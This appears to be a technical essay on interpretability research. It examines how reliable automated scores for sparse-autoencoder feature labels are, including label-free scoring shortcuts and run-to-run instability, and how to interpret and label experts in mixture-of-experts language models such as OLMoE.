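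Even a good measure cannot penalise a label for being too broad if the researcher selects almost no items that the label wrongly covers. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng calculated correlation over a uniform sample of inputs, it fell for 99.9 per cent of neurons in the extra-labels test. When they took half the inputs from the strongest activations and half at random, as OpenAI did for simulation, it fell for only 60 per cent. In the example above, a test with equal numbers of positives and random negatives would also give the broader label an F1 of 0.9995, because the label would be wrong about only one negative in a thousand.

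The researchers also tested the measures on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, to see how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, but it scored 0.66 when calculated on the top-and-random sample.

### Scoring without reading the label

Researchers often treat the level of a score as evidence in itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, reports median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that its features are interpretable. Paulo and colleagues found that random labels score about 0.51 on both tests, so these scores suggest that the labels contain some information. It's harder to say how much, because a scorer could also pick up clues from how the test items were built.

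Chen tested how accurately such clues alone could separate positives from negatives, using rules that took neither the label nor the text as input. The main experiment used 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features from GPT-2 Small. A typical run had 20 positives and 5 negatives. The language models that scored these runs had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969.

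Counting the marks works because the software marks positives and negatives differently. In a positive, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the snippet's peak. A negative has no active tokens, so the software marks random ones. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30 per cent threshold, which aren't marked in the positives, so the negatives end up with more marks.

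The invented snippet "The trial opens on 14 March 2019 in Lyon." has eight active tokens, but only four reach 30 per cent of the peak. If every positive were like this, positives would have four marks each and negatives eight. In the stored runs, positives averaged 1.9 marks and negatives 3.6.

The counting rule answers "no" if a snippet has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to negatives, and "yes" otherwise. The rule needs this number in advance, and the language models were not given it. Chen therefore tried a second rule, which assumes that the snippets with the most marks in a run are the negatives. It scored 0.905, and then 0.902 on 500 new features, where the language models scored 0.844. On a much smaller set of 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the first rule again scored much higher than the language models, but the second rule's lead was too uncertain to show that it was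 better.

Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not their marks, so Chen had to rebuild the marks. They are probably right, because a fixed version of the scoring software produced the same marks and also reproduced the stored order of the snippets in all 2,030 runs that Chen used.

The position of the peak also helps predict the correct answer. Neuronpedia's snippets for these features are 17 tokens long and centred on the peak, so 91.3 per cent of the positives peak on the ninth token. In fuzzing, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979. In simulation, predicting 1 at the ninth token and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.732.

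Other pipelines have their own clues. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres its snippets by default, but it marks every negative at the same position. Few positives have a mark there, so a rule that checks only this position scored 0.978. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 throughout the rest gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 could not have used this clue because it was not shown the order of the excerpts.

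### Did the scorers use the clues?

A test that can be passed without the label is a poor test, but the language models may still have read the label. Chen checked this by giving the negatives the same patterns of marks as the positives. Balanced accuracy is

½ [1 + P(yes | positive) − P(yes | negative)]

If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, a rule that reads only the marks is equally likely to answer "yes" for either group, so the two probabilities cancel and its expected score is ½. The counting rule's score fell accordingly, from 0.969 to 0.499. Chen also ran Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main stored scorers, on both versions of the items. Its score changed by only 0.001, so it evidently didn't depend on the marks to reveal the answer.

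The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied on position. It accepted positives with an unmarked centre 24 percentage points less often than other positives from the same run. Those snippets may be harder to judge, although Llama accepted them only 4 points less often. Chen could not test Gemini on the matched marks because Google had retired the model by then.

To test simulation without the position clue, Chen cut 64-token windows from web text at random distances from the peak, about ten for each of 49 features. Guessing the centre scored 0.003 on these windows. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, had an average correlation of 0.331 when given each feature's real label and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels between features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled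 ones. The scores with real labels are lower than the 0.732 for guessing the centre of a Neuronpedia snippet, but they are much better evidence that the labels contain useful information.

Jev scored higher on the Neuronpedia snippets, at 0.478, apparently because they are shorter rather than because their peaks are centred. In a further experiment that varied length and centring separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, and centring the peak lowered it by 0.006.

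Chen did not show that published orderings of features or autoencoders are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on both kinds of snippet, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test with criteria fixed in advance did not find that the position clue had changed their order. That test may not be sensitive enough to detect such a change. When Chen deliberately added a position clue for half the features, the test found harm in none of 200 trials, but the added clue hardly changed the order, so there was little harm to detect.

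Chen also re-scored two Gemma-2-9B autoencoders, for which Paulo and colleagues had published median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Matching the marks changed the gap between the two autoencoders' scores by only 0.004. This is limited support for the published order, because Chen's scores did not reproduce the published gap even with the original marks.

### Scores that change from run to run

A score that depends on the label can still be unreliable if it changes whenever the researcher repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this on features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time. For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation:

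ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much the same feature's score moves from run to run. If it is 0.01 and the variance between features is 0.03, the ICC is 0.75, which the researchers count as good. They call anything below 0.5 poor. These are the results for Pythia:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
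|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

When the ICC is near zero, a feature's score in one run barely predicts how it will compare with other features in the next. Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing had poor reliability in every row, even when only the wording of the label changed. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a fourth test, purity, as checking whether a feature is active mainly on inputs that match its label. Its ICC was also near zero across random draws.

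Fuzzing's poor performance here is surprising because it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. The two studies used different features, scorers and test items, so the reason for the discrepancy isn't clear.

Average scores hid most of the instability. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But when features were ranked by simulation, detection or purity score, the top ten from one random draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random lists would. Which features get chosen for further study because they scored best in a single run therefore depends largely on luck.

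The instability also affects comparisons between autoencoder designs. In every test on both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the design did. In the simulation test on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the design for less than 7 per cent.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for larger projects. Each corpus contained only 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), so many features had few activating examples. Requiring ten examples would have excluded about half the Apertus features. An ICC can also be low because the features are about equally easy to label, which leaves little variance between them. Some of the changes between corpora may be real, as when a feature specialises in one kind of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two collections of general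 web text, where specialisation is an unlikely explanation.

Labels from different runs were similar in meaning even when their scores differed substantially, so comparing the labels would not have revealed the instability.

### Controls that make a score informative

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats every label-free rule tried on the same items and a shuffled label's score does not. Hard negatives and repeated draws add further information. The table shows balanced accuracy for two invented labels that would look identical if a researcher reported only the first row.

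| Test | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Real label, random negatives | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Another feature's label | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Best rule that ignores the label | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Real label, hard negatives | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lowest and highest of five random draws | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.93 |

Label A passes every check. For label B, the low score with another feature's label suggests that the scorer uses the label it is given. But a rule could have beaten 0.86 on those items without reading anything, so the score is not impressive. The hard negatives show that label B is too broad, and the range across draws shows that its score could easily have been much higher or lower.

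Researchers can also remove the clues when they build the test. They can copy the positives' patterns of marks onto the negatives, so that a rule based only on the marks no longer works. They can also cut windows at random distances from the peak to prevent a rule from succeeding by predicting a fixed position. A quantile sample of positives is safest, and none of them should be among the examples used to write the label. If researchers have to oversample strong activations to save money, Oikarinen and colleagues' weighting method can correct the resulting correlation.

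For simulation, it helps to separate correlation within snippets from correlation between them. A scorer that gives every token in a snippet the same value can do well by identifying the active snippets, without identifying the tokens responsible. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, predicting each excerpt's true average activation at every token would score 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Of Jev's 0.331 on the randomly cut windows, 0.285 came from differences within windows and 0.045 from differences between them, so most of its score did depend on predicting individual tokens.

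Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the corpus, the method of choosing examples, the number of random draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. If a researcher can vary only one thing, they suggest varying the random draw, because it is the easiest to repeat and often changes the scores the most.

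## Tokens routed to an expert but not highlighted

A sparse-autoencoder feature is inactive on almost every token, so the few tokens that activate it are some evidence of what it responds to. The "top" feature on Neuronpedia, for example, is active on 0.131 per cent of tokens. An expert in OLMoE-1B-7B processes an average of 12.5 per cent of tokens, about 95 times as many, and a display highlights only a few of them. A reader who wants to know what the expert does also has to interpret the tokens that are not highlighted.

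### Why selection by the router is a weak sign

OLMoE's router selects the eight highest-scoring of 64 experts for every token, even if the eighth expert scored 1.31 and the ninth 1.30. *RouterInterp* defines a selected expert's routing margin as its score minus the ninth-highest score. Tokens with margins of 0.01 and 4 both count as routed to the expert.

Training also pushes tokens towards experts that might not otherwise receive them. Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest get too little training to become useful. The usual remedy, described in *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025), is a load-balancing penalty that grows as the distribution of tokens becomes more uneven. If the coefficient that sets the penalty's strength is too large, it harms the model's performance and can make training unstable. OLMoE's coefficient was 0.01,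 ten times that of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, according to *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026).

An unusually explicit version of the penalty comes from Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*. They set a floor and a ceiling on each expert's share of the router's total probability:

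penalty = (1/N) Σ [max(0, floor − fᵢ)² + max(0, fᵢ − ceiling)²]

Here N is the number of experts and fᵢ is expert i's share. With 256 experts, the average share is 0.39 per cent, the floor is 0.05 per cent and the ceiling is 0.40 per cent. An expert whose speciality makes up only 0.01 per cent of the text needs other tokens as well to reach the floor. If an expert's speciality makes up 2 per cent of the text, the router has to send most of those tokens elsewhere to keep the expert under the ceiling. With the penalty, the proportion of experts that were hardly ever used fell from around 30 per cent to 6 per cent or less.

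*RouterInterp* adds that load balancing can spread one subject across many experts. If a training batch contains text on only a few subjects, the router still has to use all the experts, so it must divide each subject among several of them. This argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of about four million tokens can cover many subjects.

The researchers also measured how much subject matter affects routing in gpt-oss-20b. They ran about ten million tokens through the model from 16 subsets of the Pile, a large collection of scientific papers, legal documents, code and web pages. For each expert and subset, they divided the subset's share of the expert's routed tokens by its share of the whole corpus. A ratio of 1 means the expert receives that kind of text at the rate it occurs in the corpus. Most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had much higher ratios for sources such as GitHub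 or ArXiv.

Routing does correlate with domain, though. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that contain an unusually large share of the neurons important to one domain, such as medicine or code. In a version of OLMoE, the share of tokens routed to these experts was 13.5 percentage points higher for their own domain than for other domains. Across six models, the difference ranged from 3.7 to 26 points. Selection therefore gives some information about a large group of tokens, but very little about any one of them.

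A standard router's weight for an expert is not a prediction of how large an effect the expert will have. The router learns together with the rest of the model, and nothing in its training ties the weight to the length of the expert's output vector. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) describes a different kind of router, which learns to predict that length. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) compares experts' router weights and token counts with how much the model's predictions worsen when each expert is removed. Neither measure tracks the damage, and some of the experts that the router selects may even be harmful.

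### The impact score of two tokens

Herbst and colleagues' impact score avoids some of these problems by including the expert's output. For token x and expert i, it is

impact = gᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where gᵢ is the router's weight and ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. The expert can influence the model only by adding gᵢEᵢ(x) to the residual stream, and the impact score is the length of that addition.

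Suppose the router selects an expert for two tokens in "Please pay the invoice by Friday". To keep the arithmetic short, the expert's output vectors have two numbers each instead of thousands.

| Token | Router weight | Output vector | Length | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.30 | (1.2, 0.5) | 1.3 | 0.39 |
| invoice | 0.20 | (12, 5) | 13 | 2.60 |

With a cut-off of 1, the display highlights "invoice" and leaves "the" unhighlighted, even though the router gave "the" the higher weight.

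The score ignores the direction of the output. If the output at "the" were (−0.5, 1.2) instead of (1.2, 0.5), its length would still be 1.3 and its impact score would still be 0.39, so the display would look the same. But (1.2, 0.5) points in the same direction as the output at "invoice", so the expert is doing a little of what it does there. An output of (−0.5, 1.2) is at right angles to that direction, which would mean the expert was doing something else.

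### From two million tokens to twenty snippets

Herbst and colleagues ranked their 32-token snippets by the highest impact score in each. For an expert in OLMoE that receives an average share of the tokens, the search narrows like this:

| Stage | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets searched | 2,000,000 / 32 | 62,500 |
| Routed tokens | 2,000,000 × 8/64 | 250,000 |
| Snippets with at least one routed token, if routing were independent | 62,500 × 98.6% | about 61,600 |
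| Snippets kept | | 40 |
| Snippets shown to the explainer | | 20 |
| Tokens listed with an impact score | 20 × 5 | at most 100 |

The explainer therefore receives scores for at most one in every 2,500 routed tokens. Actual numbers vary because imperfect load balancing sends far more tokens to some experts than to others. Routing is not independent from one token to the next, so probably fewer snippets contain a routed token than the table suggests.

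The paper's figures highlight only high-scoring routed tokens, but the explainer and scorer see every routed token marked. The explainer also gets a list of up to five tokens per snippet, with each token's impact score and the three next tokens that the expert promotes most at that position, according to the logit lens. The scorer doesn't get impact scores.

One snippet in the published prompt is about software for making quizzes. "Diagnostics" has an impact score of 4.30, two occurrences of "quizzes" have 2.39 and 1.93, "surveys" has 2.01, and a comma has 1.41. The words "are" and "the" are also marked but have no listed scores. The marks show the explainer that the router selected the expert for these two words, but not how large the expert's output was.

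Marking every routed token lets the explainer judge whether the expert is active continuously or only here and there, as its prompt requires, which would be impossible from five tokens. But the scorer has to decide whether the label describes the marked tokens, so a label that accurately describes "diagnostics" and "quizzes" may look wrong if most of the marks are on words like "are".

Only a tiny share of the missing routed tokens are in the chosen snippets. At the average rate, a 32-token snippet contains four routed tokens. If routing were independent, 80 per cent of snippets would contain five or fewer, so the list would include every routed token in those snippets. Almost all of the other 249,900 routed tokens are in snippets that neither the explainer nor the reader sees.

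A single extra number would help. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, use impact scores to decide which experts to delete from a model to save memory. They average the scores over all of an expert's routed tokens, a calculation that *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) writes as

S = (1/|X|) Σ g(x) ‖E(x)‖, summed over the routed tokens X

If a display's highest impact score is 4.3, the highlighted tokens are only somewhat stronger than usual when the average is 3.1, but are extreme cases when it is 0.2.

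### Measuring specialisation across all routed tokens

Herbst and colleagues also developed two specialisation scores that cover all of an expert's routed tokens, including the unhighlighted ones. They first sorted the model's vocabulary into k clusters, using the unembedding matrix to find tokens that the model treats as similar. With k = 50, one cluster contained three-digit numbers. With k = 5,000, one cluster covered bees and honey, and another covered ghosts, wizards and vampires.

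They then ran a million tokens through the model and calculated how each expert's tokens were distributed over the clusters. Routing specialisation uses the tokens the router sends to the expert. Functional specialisation uses the tokens the expert's output promotes, according to the logit lens. This second measure is unreliable in early layers because the logit lens is unreliable there.

In both cases, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's distribution P and the average distribution Q of all the experts in its layer:

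S = ½ Σ P(c) log₂[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂[Q(c)/M(c)]

c runs over the clusters, and M is the midpoint of the two distributions, (P + Q)/2. The score is 0 if the expert's distribution matches the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions have no clusters in common. Suppose the layer's tokens are split evenly between two clusters. For an expert with 90 per cent of its tokens in one cluster, M is (0.7, 0.3) and the score is about 0.15. A score of 0.4 therefore indicates strong specialisation.

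A small sample of tokens will differ from the average by chance, so the researchers calculated the score an expert would get if the same number of tokens were drawn at random from Q, and subtracted this baseline.

### Three experts in OLMoE

The researchers describe three experts in detail. The table shows their specialisation scores with the smallest and largest number of clusters.

| Expert | Layer | Routing, k = 10 | Routing, k = 5,000 | Functional, k = 10 | Functional, k = 5,000 |
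|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX bracket closer | 15 | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 14 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Name fragments | 9 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket closer is labelled as closing mathematical environments in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulae. In a dense formula, the router sends it many kinds of tokens, including variables, formatting commands and punctuation. Its impact scores are highest on single letters such as C, k and H. In LaTeX, a bold C is written `\mathbf{C}`, so a closing brace comes right after the letter, and the expert's output promotes closing braces. A reader who looked only at the highlighted letters might call it an expert on variable names.

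The role-playing-game expert is an even clearer example of highlighted words that reveal little about what an expert does. The router mainly sends it common words such as "and", "of" and "into". The highest impact scores are on words just before a specialised term. At "and" in a list of character types from a video game, the expert promotes the names of other character types. After "go into", it promotes "instance" and "dungeon", which are places that players enter. The expert's label, about mechanics, statistics and character classes in games, fits the surrounding text and the promoted tokens but not the highlighted words.

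The name-fragment expert is different because its routed tokens are distinctive. Its label covers names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones. The highlighted tokens are fragments such as "iy" in "Riyaz", and the expert tends to promote other fragments with similar spelling. One of its top examples is GuruFocus.com, a financial website. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the expert detects spelling patterns, not the origin of names. Its routing scores are among the highest in the model, but its functional scores are fairly low because it promotes many different fragments.

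Functional scores in late layers are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. Part of the increase is automatic, because scores tend to rise with the number of clusters whatever the experts do. Dividing a cluster can reveal a difference between two distributions but can't remove one. Comparing functional and routing scores at the same k is more informative. At 5,000 clusters, the bracket closer's functional score is more than five times its routing score, so what it promotes is much more unusual than what it receives.

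An expert with a low routing score may still receive specialized text, because the clusters group tokens by identity, regardless of context. An "and" from a game guide and an "and" from a recipe fall into the same cluster, so the score could be low even if the router sent the expert only the first kind.

The scores also give some information about the unhighlighted tokens. Imagine moving tokens between clusters until the expert's distribution matches the layer's average. Standard inequalities for the Jensen–Shannon divergence limit the share that one would have to move. At k = 5,000, the approximate ranges are:

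| Expert | Share of routed tokens | Share of promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX bracket closer | 7–30% | 35–67% |
| Role-playing games | 10–37% | 42–72% |
| Name fragments | 18–48% | 13–42% |

The functional score counts each token equally, whatever its impact score, so a hundred highlighted tokens out of 250,000 could not account for the bracket closer's 35 per cent minimum. The expert's output must also be unusual on many tokens that a display would leave out. The output on those tokens need not be meaningful, because an expert that added the same arbitrary vector at every token would also score highly.

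The result is most puzzling for the game expert. Even if 1 per cent of the two million tokens came from text about role-playing games, which is a generous estimate, and the router sent all of them to this expert, that would be 20,000 tokens, or 8 per cent of an average expert's total. Unless this expert receives far fewer tokens than average, most of its routed tokens have nothing to do with games. Yet at least 42 per cent of the tokens it promotes depart from the layer's average. Either it also promotes game terms in ordinary text, which is conceivable because "class", "experience" and "instance" are also ordinary words, or it has other specialities that the display doesn't show.

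### What the expert may be doing at unhighlighted tokens

A low impact score has several possible explanations, and different ones may be right for different tokens.

The router had to select eight experts, so it may have included this one even though it contributed little to the output. An experiment on OLMoE by Engmann and colleagues provides some support for this. At 500 token positions per layer, they removed the selected experts one after another, starting with the one with the highest router weight. In the five layers they tested between the first and the tenth, removing seven of the eight experts increased the model's average loss by less than 0.083. An increase of 0.083 is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct next token by about 0.92. In the last layer, removing seven increased the loss by 0.431, equivalent to a factor of 0.65.

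Most selections in the earlier layers therefore seem to matter little for the next token. But the remaining expert or later layers may compensate for the removed experts, so a small loss does not prove that those experts were doing nothing.

The expert may also be responding weakly to the same pattern. The name-fragment expert might have a large output at "iy" in "Riyaz" and a smaller one at a fragment that also occurs in many English words. This explanation is the most convenient for a reader because the label would still apply to the unhighlighted tokens.

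It is also possible that the expert has a different role in which its outputs are shorter. Zhou and colleagues show that experts have the internal structure for this. They measured the contribution of each neuron inside an expert, which for a single token is

router weight × size of the neuron's activation × length of its output weights

They combined these contributions over all the tokens in a domain and selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different domains. Neurons that were important to only one domain tended to concentrate in particular experts, but those experts usually also contained neurons for other domains.

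An expert could therefore use one group of neurons for LaTeX and another for medical text. If the medical group always produced shorter outputs, it would never appear in the display. *RouterInterp* proposes that experts typically combine several unrelated specialities. Neither study shows that the hidden specialities have shorter outputs, so this would have to be checked for each expert.

Finally, the expert may add information that helps predict later words. The game expert does this for the next word when it promotes character types at "and". An expert can also affect words further ahead, because attention in later layers can copy information to later positions. For instance, at the first word of a long list, it might add information that becomes useful only at the end.

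The expert's layer limits how far ahead its output can affect predictions. OLMoE has 16 layers, numbered from 0 to 15, so no attention follows the bracket closer in layer 15, and its output at a token can affect only the prediction of the next token. The game expert has one layer of attention after it, and the name-fragment expert has six.

### Telling the explanations apart

To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher needs to know the direction of the expert's output at unhighlighted tokens and how the model's predictions change when that output is removed, neither of which a display includes.

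| Explanation | Direction of the output | Effect of removing the output at that token |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental routing | No consistent relation to the highlighted tokens | Little change anywhere |
| Weaker response to the same pattern | Similar to the highlighted tokens | A smaller change of the same kind |
| Different role | Similar within another group of tokens | A different kind of change |
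| Preparation for later text | Could be similar or different | Changes in predictions further ahead |

A practical version would start with perhaps 1,000 routed tokens, sampled at quantiles of impact score. The researcher would save the expert's output vector at each token and calculate its cosine similarity with the average output at the highlighted tokens. If the expert adds much the same vector at every token, all the similarities will be high, so it is better to subtract the expert's average output first.

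If the similarities are low, the next step is to group the outputs by direction and read the text around each group. A group of medical terms, for example, would suggest that the expert has a second role. If the tokens within each group have nothing in common, incidental routing becomes more likely.

Detecting whether an expert prepares for later predictions requires removing its output at one token and measuring the predictions for many tokens afterward. Engmann and colleagues measured the effect only on the next token, so they could have missed this preparation. Some early-layer experts that seemed dispensable may have affected predictions later in the sentence.

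It also helps to look at similar tokens that the router did not send to the expert. For each feature that *RouterInterp* links to an expert, its explainer also sees text where the feature is active but the router did not select the expert. For the game expert, one could compare the word "and" in different kinds of text, with results like these invented ones:

| Source of "and" | Occurrences | Sent to the expert | Share sent |
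|---|---|---|---|
| Text about games | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Other text | 49,500 | 5,940 | 12% |

The router clearly sends game text to this expert disproportionately often, since 12 per cent is close to what an average expert receives. But 95 per cent of the routed occurrences come from other text, because there is so much more of it. Incidental routing would explain most of those well, especially if their routing margins were small. A table like this needs only the router's decisions, so it takes much less work to produce than an experiment that removes outputs.

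### Why length is an imperfect measure of effect

The impact score measures how far the expert moves the residual stream. The effect of that movement also depends on its direction and on what the other experts do, so even a perfect record of impact scores would not show how much the expert's output matters at each token.

Song and Zheng (2026) prove this in *RAZOR* with a small example. Three experts have equal router weights, and each outputs a single number. When one expert is deleted, the router's weights are rescaled so that the other two count equally. In the first case the outputs are 8, 3 and 10, which average 7. In the second they are 8, 3 and −10, which average 1/3. The impact scores are the same in both cases because 10 and −10 have the same magnitude.

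| Expert deleted | Change in the average, first case | Change in the average, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Output of 8 | 0.50 | 3.83 |
| Output of 3 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Output of 10 or −10 | 1.50 | 5.17 |

Deleting the expert with the lowest impact score makes the most difference in the first case and the least in the second. No rule based only on router weights and output lengths could be right in both cases.

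In general, if the router does not replace the deleted expert, the change is

w/(1 − w) × ‖f − c‖

where w is the expert's weight, f is its output and c is the combined output of all the selected experts. A long output matters little if it is close to what the others produce together. A short one can matter a great deal if it pulls against them.

Lasby and colleagues justify using impact scores with an upper limit on the damage. When they delete expert j, the router selects another expert i in its place, with a weight no larger than the original weight g. The main part of the resulting change is at most

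g (‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖)

The first term, g‖fⱼ‖, is the deleted expert's impact score. The second depends on the replacement, so a low impact score alone doesn't guarantee a low limit. The limit also doesn't show how much of the two outputs will cancel out.

Deleting experts from real models provides a rough test of how much these differences matter. Song and Zheng removed half the experts from GLM-4.7-Flash and measured its average score on nine tasks:

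| How they chose which experts to keep | Average score |
|---|---|
| No experts removed | 44.8 |
| Most often selected by the router | 27.9 |
| Highest average impact score | 34.5 |
| Greatest change in output when deleted, allowing for a replacement | 40.1 |

Impact scores worked considerably better than counting selections, and taking the other experts into account worked better still. The three methods ranked in the same order on a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Part of the gain from taking the other experts into account may come from a different way of averaging over tokens, which gives more weight to occasional large effects. The experiment tests whole experts rather than individual tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about which tokens a display should highlight.

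An output's effect also depends on its direction relative to the vector already in the residual stream, so *TENP* (2026) adds a measure of how far an expert's output differs in direction from its input. Suppose the residual stream holds (10, 0) and an expert adds either (2, 0) or (0, 2). The impact score is 2 in both cases. Adding (2, 0) only makes the vector longer, and the model rescales the vector before calculating its logits, so the predictions would stay the same if nothing else changed. Adding (0, 2) turns the vector by about 11 degrees, which can change the predictions.

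Impact scores are especially hard to compare between layers. When Engmann and colleagues set a single expert's output to zero, the residual stream moved by a distance equal to that expert's impact score at that token. The average distance rose 41-fold in OLMoE, from 0.0041 in the first layer to 0.1697 in the last. Distances grew by a comparable amount in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, but the effect of removing an expert on predictions did not become concentrated in the late layers, as it did in OLMoE. A single cut-off for the whole model would highlight many tokens in the late layers and almost none in the early ones, regardless of what the experts there were doing.

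## Whether one label fits an expert

The label on OLMoE's role-playing-game expert describes its strongest outputs, but probably only a small share of the tokens it processes. Whether a better label exists depends on what experts are like, and researchers disagree about that. There are five main accounts:

- **Broad domains.** An expert handles a subject such as biology or computer code, and its label should name the subject.
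- **Tokens.** An expert handles particular words, symbols or parts of speech, whatever the text is about.
- **Narrow tasks.** Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert usually does one specific job, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.
- **Several unrelated roles.** In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue that a typical expert combines specialities that have little to do with each other, so its label needs several parts.
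- **Geometry.** Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routers send similar internal states to the same experts, and that this similarity often doesn't match any human category.

### Counting routed tokens

The oldest evidence comes from tables of routed tokens. Researchers run text through a model, record where the router sends each token, and look for experts that receive an unusual share of some word or subject. According to *RouterInterp*, such tables for ST-MoE, a 2022 model, showed that the degree of specialisation varied greatly. In 2024, Mixtral's developers found no obvious link between experts and topics, and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. OLMoE's developers, by contrast, found that different domains used markedly different experts.

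Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts specialise little because its developers used sparse upcycling, which creates the experts by copying parts of an already trained network. They also doubt an earlier finding from OpenMoE, another model, that routing depends on the token and not on its context. When they put "apple" in an everyday text and a programming text, gpt-oss-20b selected mostly the same experts in its first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

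Lasy and colleagues measured how much the token alone reveals. For one layer in each of two models, they tried to predict which experts the router would select, and scored the predictions with F1:

| Information used for the prediction | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| The token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| The token and the one before it | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The token account is therefore partly right for OLMoE and mostly wrong for gpt-oss-20b, at least in these layers.

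A list of routed tokens can also hide a role that depends on context. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew a word cloud of the tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B sends to one of its experts, and the largest words were "the", "and" and "of". Removing the most common words and emphasising more distinctive ones still left one of the expert's two themes, algorithms, barely readable. Part of that theme comes from symbols such as "<=", which suggest an algorithm only when the reader can see the surrounding code. *DBES* (2026) calls this kind of mistake the "single token fallacy".

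### Single labels with high scores

Herbst and colleagues have reason to expect one label to be enough, because the neurons inside experts seem to be less polysemantic than those of ordinary feed-forward layers. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a verb or part of a LaTeX fraction. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations of only a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, the single best neuron was often almost as good as a larger group, while in dense models it was often much worse. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than a related dense model with seven billion.

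The comparison somewhat favours the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the router had already partly sorted them. If 90 per cent of those tokens had the property being tested, a probe that labelled every token positive would get an F1 of 0.95. More importantly, an expert may be hard to label even if its individual neurons are easy to label, because it contains so many of them.

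The more direct evidence comes from the labels. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of a third model, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. The labels describe several kinds of job:

- **Word formation:** one OLMoE expert responds to "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes fragments of other unusual words.
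- **Grammar:** one ERNIE expert responds to "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like" and "alike".
- **Subject matter:** one OLMoE expert promotes patent and legal terms, and one Qwen3 expert deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.
- **Format:** the LaTeX bracket closer is the main example.

The scores show that these labels fit the experts' strongest outputs. Each expert's ten positive test examples came from the same 40 top-ranked snippets as the explainer's examples, and the ten negatives were top snippets for other experts in the layer. To score well, a label only has to distinguish one expert's top snippets from those of other experts, so the scores provide very little information about whether the label fits the expert's ordinary tokens.

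### Five labels that failed

Herbst and colleagues also examined five labels with unusually low scores, comparing each label with what they thought the expert was really responding to.

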